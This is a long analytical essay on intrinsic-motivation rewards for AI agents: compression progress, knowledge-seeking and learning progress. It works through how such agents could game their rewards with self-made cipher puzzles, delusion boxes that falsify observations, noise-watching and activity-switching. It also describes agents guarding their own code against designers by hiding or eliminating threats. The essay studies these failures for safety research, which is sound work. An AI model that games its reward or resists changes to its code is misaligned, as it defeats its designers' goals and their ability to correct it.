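Yudkowsky gave his own account in a talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces as an abridged transcript. He recalls raising the point in the question period after Schmidhuber spoke at "an early singularity summit". Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an online reference entry, tells the story in the third person. It places the exchange at the 2009 Singularity Summit and adds that the device would generate its own secrets and encrypt highly regular streams. The entry shares much of its terminology with the Stanford talk, so it probably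 isn't an independent account.

In both accounts, Schmidhuber was proposing a utility function for AI, meaning the single score that an AI should try to maximise. Yudkowsky, somewhat sarcastically, calls it "the one true utility function", and according to the Arbital entry, Schmidhuber called it the best and most moral one. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that live-blogged the summit, describes a talk about how compression progress explains curiosity, art, science and humour, and mentions neither a proposal for AI's ultimate goal nor Yudkowsky's question. The live blog may have missed them, but the evidence that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as AI's ultimate goal comes from his critic's side. Whether or not he did, the objection applies to any agent that receives compression progress as a reward.

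### A million bits from a 256-bit key

Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it, and shows the result and then the key. The calculations that follow apply Schmidhuber's formula to invented but plausible program lengths.

The agent earns no reward while the stream is arriving. Each bit looks random, so the compressor needs one bit to store it, both before and after learning from it. When the key appears, the old compressor needs 1,000,256 bits for the stream and the key. The new compressor stores the 256-bit key and a program that regenerates the stream from it. If that program takes 5,000 bits, the reward is 995,000 bits.

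In the next round the device uses a new key. The compressor already has the program and needs perhaps 100 bits to record that the program applies again, so the reward rises to 999,900 bits. Ten rounds yield a total of 9,994,100 bits, with no decline in the reward per round.

Schmidhuber's red boxes yield less and less reward as the compressor learns the family their patterns belong to. The device's reward doesn't decline this way, because knowing exactly how a good cipher works doesn't help anyone who lacks the key.

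The device is only slightly better than the red boxes while they are new. A new box yields 940 bits of reward for every 1,000 bits observed, and the device yields nearly 1,000. No source of data could do much better, since a compressor can always copy an observation in full and so never needs to use much more than one bit for each bit observed. The device's main advantage is that it stays close to this limit for as long as the agent keeps watching.

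The device has to choose the key itself and keep it hidden. If the agent chose the key, the key would already be in its history when the stream began. A compressor that implemented the cipher could then predict every bit, and the agent would get no reward.

Discounting future rewards doesn't remove the temptation either, because an impatient agent would make shorter puzzles. Suppose the agent records 1,000 bits per step and values each reward 1% less for every step of delay. A million-bit stream takes 1,000 steps to record, so its reward has a present value of only about 43 bits. But a 10,000-bit stream takes ten steps, and its reward has a present value of about 9,000 bits.

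### How much depends on computing time

According to Looks, whether the objection holds depends on how the agent trades off a compression program's length against its running time, and on which programs the agent can find.

If running time is ignored and the agent can use any program, the objection fails. The agent can store the first few hundred bits of the stream and a program that tries every possible key until one reproduces those bits. The program can then use that key to generate the rest of the stream. The agent therefore has a short description of the stream before it sees the key, and seeing the key barely shortens that description.

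Penalizing running time changes this less than one might expect. Looks considers the speed prior, a measure under which each doubling of the running time counts as much as one extra bit of program. Schmidhuber's variant of the reward, which adds the logarithm of the running time, works the same way. Testing all the seeds in Rayhawk's example takes about n × 2ⁿ steps. Regenerating the sequence takes about 2ⁿ steps even for an agent that knows the seed, because the sequence is that long. The search therefore multiplies the running time by about n, so knowing the seed saves only about log n bits. For a 20-bit seed, that is a little over 4 bits, out of a sequence of more than a million.

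The same accounting gives a somewhat larger figure for the 256-bit key, because the stream is far shorter than 2²⁵⁶ bits and the search takes nearly all of the time. Trying every key takes about 2²⁶⁴ steps, which adds 264 bits to the 256 stored bits of the stream. For an agent with the key, the total is 256 bits for the key plus about 20 for the time needed to generate a million bits. The table leaves out the fixed lengths of the programs.

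| Agent | Cost of stream and key before learning (bits) | Cost after learning (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computer, time is free | about 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Unlimited computer, pays the logarithm of the time | about 520 | about 276 | about 244 |
| Real computer that cannot search the keys | 1,000,256 | 256 | 1,000,000 |

The middle row's 244 bits would hardly tempt an agent away from its red boxes, but no real agent could have the compressor in the first two rows. The time penalty only changes the score, and the compressor must still run the search. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A real agent would therefore get the million bits.

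Looks takes the objection seriously because Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power, and those agents can't search for the seed. The objection doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited power, but such an agent also has much less need for a reward that indicates where its compressor might improve.

Rayhawk's numbers pose less of a problem than Yudkowsky's device. An agent that can process a sequence of 2ⁿ bits could test every n-bit seed with about n times as much work, which is easy for a 20-bit seed. A seed long enough to resist this search, say 128 bits, would produce a sequence too long for anyone to store. The puzzle works best with a long key and a stream of modest length, as in the million-bit example.

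An agent can also be too weak for the puzzle. To collect the reward, it has to work out that the key explains the stream and then run the cipher. The neural-network predictors in the noise experiments would be very unlikely to learn a modern cipher from examples, so they still couldn't predict the stream after the key appeared. The agents at risk are those that can write and run programs but can't break codes. Such an agent wouldn't need to build any hardware, because it could ask an ordinary computer for a long pseudorandom sequence and then for the seed. Weaker agents would need easier puzzles, and their compressors might eventually learn the whole family of puzzles.

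### What the key reveals about the world

A Bayesian agent rewarded for information gain would earn very little from the device. The argument here is a derivation from the definitions. Let K be the key and S the stream. The agent knows how the cipher works and considers all 2²⁵⁶ keys equally likely, so its uncertainty about K is 256 bits. The stream follows from the key with no further element of chance. Whatever the agent learns from seeing both is therefore something it learns about K:

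information gain from S and K = initial uncertainty about K = 256 bits

An ideal Bayesian agent gets nearly all of this from the first few hundred bits of the stream, because almost every wrong key would have produced different bits. The rest of the stream, and then the key itself, barely change its beliefs. If the agent initially gave odds of one in a thousand that the device was encrypting something and not emitting noise, learning that it was encrypting would add about 10 bits, but only once.

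The total for a round is above zero but almost 4,000 times smaller than the reward for compression progress. A new key adds up to 256 bits, but the agent could also gain those bits by reading keys off a list, so it has no reason to do the encryption.

The two rewards differ because compression progress also rewards the agent for overcoming its own computational limits. When the key appears, the limited agent learns little about the world but can now do a calculation that it couldn't do before. Such progress is often worth rewarding, since a reward that ignored it would also ignore progress in mathematics. A mathematician who proves a theorem learns something that already followed from the axioms, which a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have known from the start.

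The comparison also makes information gain look better than it is, because the derivation assumes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A practical agent can only approximate its beliefs. If its approximation treated the stream as noise until the key appeared, it could then record a large and mostly spurious gain.

### Whether the agent has cheated

The word "wireheading" doesn't fit the device well. Under Africa and Ting's criterion, an action is not wireheading if it changes the observations only by changing the world, as building a machine on a table does. The camera records the machine accurately, and the compressor can describe the history in fewer bits once it has the key. Nobody has tampered with the reward calculation. The case is closer to reward gaming, since the designers wanted understanding but rewarded saved bits.

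Making puzzles this way is hard to distinguish from wireheading, though. Suppose the agent ran the same cipher in software between its camera and its memory, while the camera pointed at a blank wall. That would be a delusion box, and using it would be wireheading. Yet the compressor would receive exactly the same bits as it would from the machine, and the reward would be the same. Protecting the camera and the memory would prevent the software version but leave the agent free to build the machine.

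A rule against rewarding an agent for data it made itself would remove the reward for experiments as well as puzzles, because experiments also make data. A chemist mixes substances that might never have met in nature to see a result she can't yet predict. The difference seems to be whether the discovery is useful elsewhere. The chemist's result applies to other mixtures, while the key to a self-made puzzle explains one stream, which existed only so that the key could explain it. Compression progress measured on the agent's past history doesn't capture this difference, because it doesn't measure how useful a discovery is outside the data already stored.

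### Weighting the data by importance

Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on a pseudorandom sequence would have zero weight, while progress on the contents of books or images of human faces would have positive weight. He calls this "weighted compression progress" and concedes that it is somewhat less elegant than the original, though perhaps more practical.

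He also thinks the weights make the theory describe people more accurately. Faces and personal relationships interest us far more than other equally compressible data. In Looks's view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in our experience of having bodies.

Adding weights for important subjects weakens the theory considerably. Schmidhuber claimed that one simple quantity accounts for the interest of art, science and jokes alike. Much of the explanation would now depend on the weights, which somebody has to supply. A fixed list of important subjects would also have the same weakness that Schmidhuber saw in EURISKO's measure of interest. It might give no weight to a science that nobody had thought of yet.

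It is also unclear what the weights should apply to. Suppose the device encrypts portraits instead of zeros. If the designers weight the data by how it looks after decryption, the stream counts as faces and the agent can keep earning reward from it. If they weight the data by how it looks on arrival, the stream counts as noise and earns nothing, but the agent also earns nothing for discovering real order in data that at first seemed random, which is what compression progress was meant to encourage. Arbital calls this general pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers add a penalty to rule out one bad option, the agent's next-best option is often a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

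A designer could instead make the intrinsic reward much smaller than the task reward. Suppose success at the task earns one point and each saved bit earns a millionth of a point. A round with the device would then earn about one point, so the agent might still prefer it to a difficult task. A new red box would earn less than a thousandth of a point. Any weight low enough to make the device unattractive would also leave almost no reward for ordinary curiosity.

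### Foreseeing the maximum of a reward

Someone can accept the objection and still think that better compression is valuable and that understanding the world is good in itself, because many things are good in moderation and terrible as the only goal. Yudkowsky agreed with Schmidhuber that science improves compression. In MIRI's transcript, he concluded that it is hard to foresee what will maximise a reward, because a capable agent searches a larger or different set of options than those that come to a person's mind.

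Arbital describes a designer who considers several things the agent might do and finds that art and science would score highest. The reward looks safe because art and science are also good by the designer's own standards. But the agent has options the designer never considered, and one of them, the encrypting device, scores higher on the reward while being worth far less to the designer. Science increases compression, but an agent that maximises compression will do science only if nothing else increases compression more.

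Testing may not expose the mistake. An agent confined to a maze can't build a cipher machine, so it may look like a keen explorer there but behave quite differently once it has a computer. Good results from the noise experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with the same reward.

*Missing the weird alternative* speculates about why a designer might overlook the device. People may search mainly for ways of reaching a goal that they would themselves approve of. They may also pass over options unlike anything in their experience, or imagine that the agent seeks compression only when nothing more important comes up. The essay notes that chess players are a difficulty for the first explanation, because they manage to look for the moves that would hurt them most.

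Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital records Schmidhuber's reply at the summit. Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for helpful discussion, so Schmidhuber presumably knew of the seed argument by 2010, but Looks doesn't attribute any reply to him. His strongest defence may be that he offered compression progress as an account of curiosity, which in his agents works alongside external rewards. That would answer the charge that he had mistaken compression progress for a complete set of values, but an agent with a cipher machine and nothing urgent to do would still have good reason to switch the machine on.

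## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent would falsify its own observations

An agent that controlled its own inputs could write the encrypted stream straight into its observations instead of building a cipher machine. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argued that ideal agents seeking reward, goals or correct predictions would all falsify their observations, while one seeking knowledge would not make a habit of it. This is a serious theoretical reason to think that some forms of curiosity protect an agent from wireheading, but the argument is about knowledge rather than learning progress, and it applies to agents with unlimited computing power.

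### An ideal agent and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations. At the start, the agent gives every possible program q a weight ρ(q), its prior belief that q is the true environment. In AIXI, a program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. The agent discards any program that would have produced a different observation from the one it received. The remaining programs have total weight ρ(h), where h is the history of actions and observations so far.

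To choose an action, the agent considers every observation that could follow, its best reply to each, and so on into the future. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function scores each history, and a horizon function sets how much each future step counts. No computer could carry out this calculation, but Ring and Orseau use it because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and such an agent helps in studying the theoretical limits of computable ones.

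The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. When the world sends out an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(a, oᵉ)

where a is the agent's action and d is a program that the agent supplies as part of that action. The rest of the action goes to the world as usual. At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of this as their arguments require.

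They compare four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions. In the table, m is a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations show that the agent has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, each worth half as much as the one before |
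| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent discards programs | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Per step, Ring and Orseau's bounds are

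value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent will certainly use the box once the lower bound on the value of using it exceeds the upper bound on the value of abstaining, which happens when P > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. At P = 0.7, using the box is then worth at least 0.7 and abstaining at most 0.65. For an agent that already expects an average reward of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

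Both bounds make using the box look worse than it may be. The lower one assumes that the agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that doesn't exist, and the upper one assumes that a world without a box would give it perfect reward. The agent therefore switches at the threshold at the latest, and may well switch earlier. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 whether or not there was a box, it would switch as soon as P passed 0.5, even if a failed attempt earned nothing.

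A simplified agent in *AIXIjs* behaved much as this argument predicts. On the grid with the sensor-modifying square, it first searched normally for a dispenser of legitimate rewards. It could plan only six steps ahead, and once the square came within that range, it gave up the search and went straight to the square. An agent with a short planning horizon can therefore look well behaved simply because the shortcut is still too far away.

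In a footnote, Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. A Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. They don't explain why it wouldn't help, but the reason seems clear enough. The proof concerns expected utility, which the box does increase, and the machine can program the box without changing its own code. Orseau later complained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that nobody had formalised the Gödel machine well enough to say whether or how it works, so the footnote is better read as a plausible remark than as a result.

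The goal-seeking agent will use the box even more readily, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it would need ten steps to reach its goal in the world, but only three false observations to satisfy its utility function. The true route is then worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and the false one at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a predictable stream, in effect building itself a dark room. Ring and Orseau reach this conclusion by counting prediction errors. A predictor of this kind makes about −log ρ(q) errors before it has learned environment q, which with base 2 logarithms is about 30 for an environment with a prior weight of one in a billion. It makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything about the world behind it. Once worlds with a box hold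 more than half of the remaining weight, the agent blocks out the real observations, since they could only cause more errors.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and receive information. It only has to overwrite the reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they have to replace their observations altogether.

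### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, each with a box and three closed rooms. Each room is either red or blue, and the worlds differ only in the colours. Before the agent looks anywhere, all eight worlds fit its history and ρ(h) is 1. Looking into one room rules out half of the worlds and lowers ρ(h) to 0.5. After the agent has looked into all three rooms, ρ(h) is 0.125 and the agent knows which world it is in.

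If the agent instead programs the box to show a sequence of coloured shapes, it will see those shapes in all eight worlds, so they can't rule out any of the worlds and ρ(h) stays at 1. In Ring and Orseau's terms, only observations of the world outside the box can reduce the weight of the surviving programs below the combined weight of all programs that contain a box.

The agent might still use the box once or twice. If it also considered worlds without a box, trying the box would be a sensible experiment, because a successful test would rule those worlds out. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box "consistently".

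Orseau said in the interview with Muehlhauser that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent already knows whatever it would put there, so it can't learn anything from finding it. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but he wasn't sure. He also warned against confusing knowledge-seeking with a desire to predict every possible future. An agent that wanted to do that might jump into a trap where all its observations would be the same whatever it did, because it could then predict everything perfectly, while a knowledge-seeking agent would give the jump no value.

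### How far the argument goes

Ring and Orseau call their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", and say they offer proofs only where possible. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

A more important gap is that the statement about the knowledge-seeker applies only to its "optimal" version, which already knows which environment it is in. This agent has nothing to learn, but its utility still depends on the original prior, so it behaves like a tutor who knows the answer and picks the experiments that would eliminate the most wrong theories for a pupil. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly, and they later write as though they had shown this.

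They base the expectation on a comparison with AIXI, but according to *AIXIjs*, AIXI doesn't always converge to what an informed agent would do, because it may eventually decide that its current behaviour is good enough and stop exploring. Orseau (2011) gives better support in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, where he proved that a knowledge-seeking agent achieves strong asymptotic optimality for a class of horizon functions. This means roughly that in the long run it does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The proof makes it much more plausible that what holds for the informed agent also holds for the learning one, at least in deterministic environments.

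Hibbard's other reservation is that the knowledge-seeker has "very specialized" utility and horizon functions. He wanted a remedy for agents that people build for many different purposes, and proposed basing an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of its observations.

The horizon function may cause trouble even for an agent that seeks only knowledge. The agent cares how much it will know exactly m steps from now, and that point moves one step later with every step it takes. Suppose m is 10 and the agent has the three rooms to inspect, each of which takes one step. It has seven steps to spare, so using the box now and looking later scores just as well as looking now. Ring and Orseau break ties by the order in which the actions are listed. If the box came first, the agent would put off looking, face the same choice at the next step, and could delay forever. This follows from the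 definitions when the set of possible worlds is very small, and an agent in a world with more to learn than fits into m steps would have no steps to spare. But it shows that the conclusion depends on details that have little to do with whether knowledge can be faked.

### When the agent can lose its own code

The agents described so far cannot die, so they lose nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can change it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code.

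The reward-seeking agent comes to behave exactly like this survival agent if its code can change only into that of a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward, and if the false reward doesn't hide any other information. Once the agent has set the box to maximum reward, it can lose reward only by losing its code. It therefore watches the world for threats to its code and ignores whatever its designers wanted it to do there.

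The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because their false observations also hide threats. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which it can use the box long enough. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach that state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to stay alive, but looking causes the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

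The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its code, which makes it more cautious, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. The argument for this substitutes an agent that is rewarded whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it must also keep exploring, because staying intact doesn't guarantee surprises. The substitution makes the argument easier to follow but less precise, because seeking surprises is not the same as seeking knowledge.

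Ring and Orseau's argument falls well short of supporting their conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. An agent that observes the world honestly could still do great harm in order to learn, and it has no reason to do the tasks people give it. Adding a task reward brings back the incentive to falsify observations. BayesExp, an agent proposed by Tor Lattimore in 2013, normally pursues reward but switches to seeking knowledge for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set threshold. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, present it as a way to make a reward-seeking agent explore enough. While pursuing reward, however, it would have the same reason as any other reward-seeking agent to use a delusion box.

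### The 2011 agent and noise

The 2011 knowledge-seeker has its own serious defect, which is that it gains utility from watching coin tosses. Its hypotheses are all deterministic programs, so it can represent a sequence of tosses only as a large family of programs, each with its own fixed list of results. Each toss rules out half of the lists. After ten tosses, about a thousandth of the family's weight remains, and the agent's utility has risen as much as if it had made ten real discoveries. It is learning which list is correct, but the list never ends and the agent can't use it to learn about anything else.

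Orseau acknowledged that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and said that one could well consider this "self-delusion". The agent was supposed to resist deceiving itself, but it can get stuck watching noise even without a delusion box that lets it alter its observations.

Aslanides and colleagues explain the defect by separating two reasons why an observation can be hard to predict. Let w(ν) be the agent's belief in a possible world ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of observation e in that world. The agent's overall prediction is the average

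ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

taken over all the worlds it considers. This probability can be low because the agent is uncertain which world it is in, or because the worlds themselves are noisy. In a deterministic world, only uncertainty can make it low, so an agent that looks for improbable observations will look for information. In a noisy world, the agent can't tell the difference.

Two of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents are entropy-seeking, meaning that they prefer whatever they expect to be least predictable. The Square agent has utility −ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigns to the observation e. The Shannon agent has utility −log ξ(e), which is the observation's surprisal. *AIXIjs* calls the Shannon agent a close relative of Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, but its utility is more like the prediction-error reward that Schmidhuber had already abandoned.

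### Information gain as the reward

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the defect with an agent called KL-KSA. It considers noisy worlds as well as deterministic ones, and its utility is information gain. *AIXIjs* defines this as

information gain from e = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation, and Ent(w | e) is their entropy afterwards. Entropy is −Σ w(ν) log w(ν), which is zero if the agent is certain and highest if it considers every world equally likely. In the example with the three rooms, the agent starts with 3 bits of entropy and gains 1 bit of information from each room.

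The expected gain has a simple form. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the agent's belief in world ν by ν(e)/ξ(e). Substituting this into the definition and averaging over the possible observations gives

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ)

KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much world ν's predictions differ from the agent's average prediction. The agent therefore expects to learn only where the worlds it considers possible differ in their predictions.

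The table applies the two definitions to a single observation from each of four sources.

| Source | Expected surprisal (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A lever that either always or never rings a bell, with equal odds | 1 | 1 |
| A coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| A coin that is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| A pattern that the agent has programmed into the box | 0 | 0 |

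The agent predicts that the doubtful coin will land heads with probability 0.75. Its expected surprisal is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information about the coin. The other 0.5 is noise, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, in which case each toss adds one bit of randomness. The Shannon agent counts both parts, so it would rather toss a coin that it knows to be fair, for which the expected surprisal is 1 bit.

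The formula also gives a more direct argument against the delusion box than Ring and Orseau's, because it applies to an agent that is still learning and doesn't start from one that knows its environment. If the agent knows that it has a box and knows what its program will produce, every possible world gives the same prediction for the next observation. All the divergences are then zero, so the agent expects to learn nothing. The same argument applies to noise, provided that the agent knows how the noise behaves. An agent with nothing left to learn anywhere would be indifferent to the box.

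An individual observation can have negative information gain. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two theories and then sees something that leaves it undecided between them. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so it receives a penalty of 0.53, even though many people would call the observation an important discovery. But the expected gain is never negative, so the possibility of such a penalty doesn't deter the agent from making observations.

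#### What the 2013 agent learns

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI may learn only the consequences of the course of action it chooses. They also show that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. In their toy experiments, the agent behaved as the theory predicted. Orseau also expected it to be less of a "monomaniac" than the 2011 agent, leaving a source of information to explore elsewhere before coming back.

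*AIXIjs* reports a theorem by Orseau that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal for information gain in general environments, while the Square and Shannon agents have a comparable guarantee only in deterministic ones. *AIXIjs* also advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy counts as optimal if no alternative could do better from there.

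The agent also cannot always become certain which world it is in. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and the agent can always construct a similar hypothesis with a later date.

#### Hooked on noise

The *AIXIjs* software includes a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", which compares the three knowledge-seeking agents on a small grid. One square produces a stream of random observations that tell the agent nothing about the rest of the grid. The Square and Shannon agents became hooked on it and did not explore, while KL-KSA explored normally.

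In a related run, KL-KSA explored a maze without any such distraction. The agent was uncertain about every square of the 10-by-10 grid, including where the walls were. It first reached the reward dispenser at step 72. By step 200 it had long since visited every square it could reach, but it was still motivated to explore. The dispenser dispensed rewards with a probability of 0.75, so the agent could not be sure after one visit that a square was empty.

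Another result is a reason not to read too much into these demonstrations. On a grid where the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location, the Square and Shannon agents collected considerably more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward. The thesis does not explain why. It may be partly because the dispenser is itself a source of randomness, so an entropy-seeking agent that finds it has a good reason to stay. Such an agent would look successful at the task because of the same attraction to randomness that makes it fail in front of the noisy square.

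"Hooked on noise" supports the claim about randomness but not the claim about delusion, because the noisy square was part of the grid and the agent could not control what the square showed.

### A learner that sets its own lessons

None of these papers analyses an agent rewarded for learning progress, so applying their argument to one is an inference. The argument gives less assurance that such an agent would not falsify its observations than it gives for the ideal knowledge-seeker.

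Orseau's intuition was that an agent already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. This is true of an ideal agent, which knows a program's output if it knows the program, but a limited agent can write a short program without knowing what it will produce. If a curious agent has a separate predictor and controller, the controller may also choose a pattern that the predictor has never seen. The predictor then makes errors and improves, which generates reward.

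Real agents are far from the ideal. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that a 6-by-6 grid with only two kinds of square has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion, which is too many to keep in memory as separate hypotheses. They had to give their agents a much smaller set of hypotheses, and they describe the algorithms as models of rational behaviour, not practical designs.

Suppose a learning-progress agent has a delusion box and uses it to show its predictor an easy pattern. With the numbers from the earlier example, the agent earns 0.9 bits over four observations. Its controller then programs the box to show a different pattern, and the agent earns another 0.9 bits. An ideal agent in the same position would have zero information gain throughout, because it would learn nothing from the patterns about the world outside the box.

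This inference holds only if the predictor can't at first work out the pattern from the program. In Ring and Orseau's framework the program is part of the action, and Schmidhuber's compressor stores every action along with the observations. A compressor that could read and run the program would predict the whole lesson and get no reward from it. A neural network that receives only the pictures, or that can't interpret an unfamiliar program, couldn't predict the lesson this way and could still be rewarded for learning it.

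The agent also needs a lasting supply of things its predictor can learn, and fresh cipher keys don't help if the predictor is too weak to learn the cipher. It would be easier for the agent to show the predictor a single random picture until the predictor has memorised it, and then show another. This could easily happen in a setup like Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where the fixed pictures that the agents were supposed to learn were themselves random patterns of pixels. Schmidhuber's full formula would not reward such memorising, but a score based only on prediction errors would count each picture as progress.

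The box helps only if the agent measures its progress on the observations that come out of it. The controller also has to discover that programming new lessons increases its reward, though it needn't understand that it is deceiving itself. A few lucky attempts followed by reward could be enough, as with any other action in reinforcement learning.

Even then, the box has an advantage only if the agent learns faster there than from the rest of the world. If an agent had to walk eight steps between real patterns and study each for four, it would gain 0.9 bits every twelve steps, or 0.075 bits per step, compared with 0.225 in front of the box. In a room where new patterns of the same difficulty lay within immediate reach, the box would offer no advantage until the agent had learned them all.

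## How the scoring of progress can be exploited

An agent can earn reward for progress it hasn't made, even without a delusion box. If the scoring formula compares the wrong two errors, the agent can be rewarded for the difference between them while its sensors work properly and its code is unchanged. This is reward gaming rather than wireheading, so a better formula should be able to fix it.

### Switching from hard activities to easy ones

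Suppose a robot keeps a running record of its prediction error and treats any fall as progress. Its error is 0.9 while it waves its arm at random and 0.1 while it stands still. Each time it stops waving, its error falls by 0.8 and it receives a reward of 0.8, although it has learned nothing about either activity. If practice at grasping lowered its error by 0.01 per attempt, the robot would need 80 attempts to earn the reward it gets from stopping once.

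Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, found this fault in a group of earlier designs, including one by Kaplan and Oudeyer. Those robots compared their recent average error with the error they expected soon, even if the two errors came from different activities. The fault hadn't shown up because researchers had tested the method only on robots with a single kind of activity, such as moving the head and predicting where bright points would appear. A robot with several activities would compare, for example, its error at gripping an object with its error at predicting another creature's reaction. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) describes the same drawback: an agent with both simple and complex situations available will alternate between them, so that its error keeps rising and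 dropping.

In the designs that Oudeyer and colleagues criticised, however, the reward is negative when the error rises, so the robot loses 0.8 when it starts waving again, and its total reward over a full cycle is zero. Switching therefore mainly tempts a robot that looks only one step ahead, or whose formula ignores negative progress. A short-sighted robot wouldn't choose to start waving, but it might start through a random exploratory action. Stopping would then be the most rewarding thing it could do, so it would tend to abandon difficult activities just after beginning them.

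Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), the system that Oudeyer and colleagues proposed instead, compares errors only within similar situations. The robot stores each experience as sensor readings and motor settings, together with what happened next. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds more than a fixed number of them, the program splits it in two. It splits along one sensor reading or motor setting, at the value that makes the outcomes on each side as uniform as possible.

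Each region has its own predictor and list of errors. To measure progress in a region, the program averages about 25 of the region's latest errors and subtracts the result from the same average taken 15 entries earlier. The robot usually chooses the action that leads to the region with the greatest recent progress. In the example, the list for waving reads 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and the list for standing still reads 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Neither list shows any progress, however often the robot switches between the two actions.

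This protection works only if the regions separate hard activities from easy ones. Before the first split, all activities share one list, so alternating between a hard and an easy one still earns reward. The same could happen later if a hard and an easy activity ended up in one region. The splitting rule doesn't prevent this, because it is based on how much the outcomes vary, not on how hard they are to predict. Hou and colleagues get a similar protection without regions, since their error model estimates the old error for the particular observation and action being scored.

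Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. Depending on the pitch of the sound the robot made, the toy moved at random, stood still or jumped to the robot. The jump was easy to predict, but the distance to a stationary toy was harder because it depended on the speed of both wheels. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, and later moved on to the stationary toy. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

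The researchers measured that result on separate test data and switched off learning during each test. The robot's reward didn't depend on this test, so the robot couldn't inflate its result. But they compared IAC only with random action and with a robot that sought the largest errors. They didn't test a version that measured progress across all activities at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much the regions contributed.

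### Forgetting and relearning

A neural network that trains on new material often overwrites what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A controller can therefore make its predictor forget a subject by training it on something else for long enough. If the formula ignores negative progress, the controller loses no reward when the predictor forgets, and it can earn reward again when the predictor relearns the subject.

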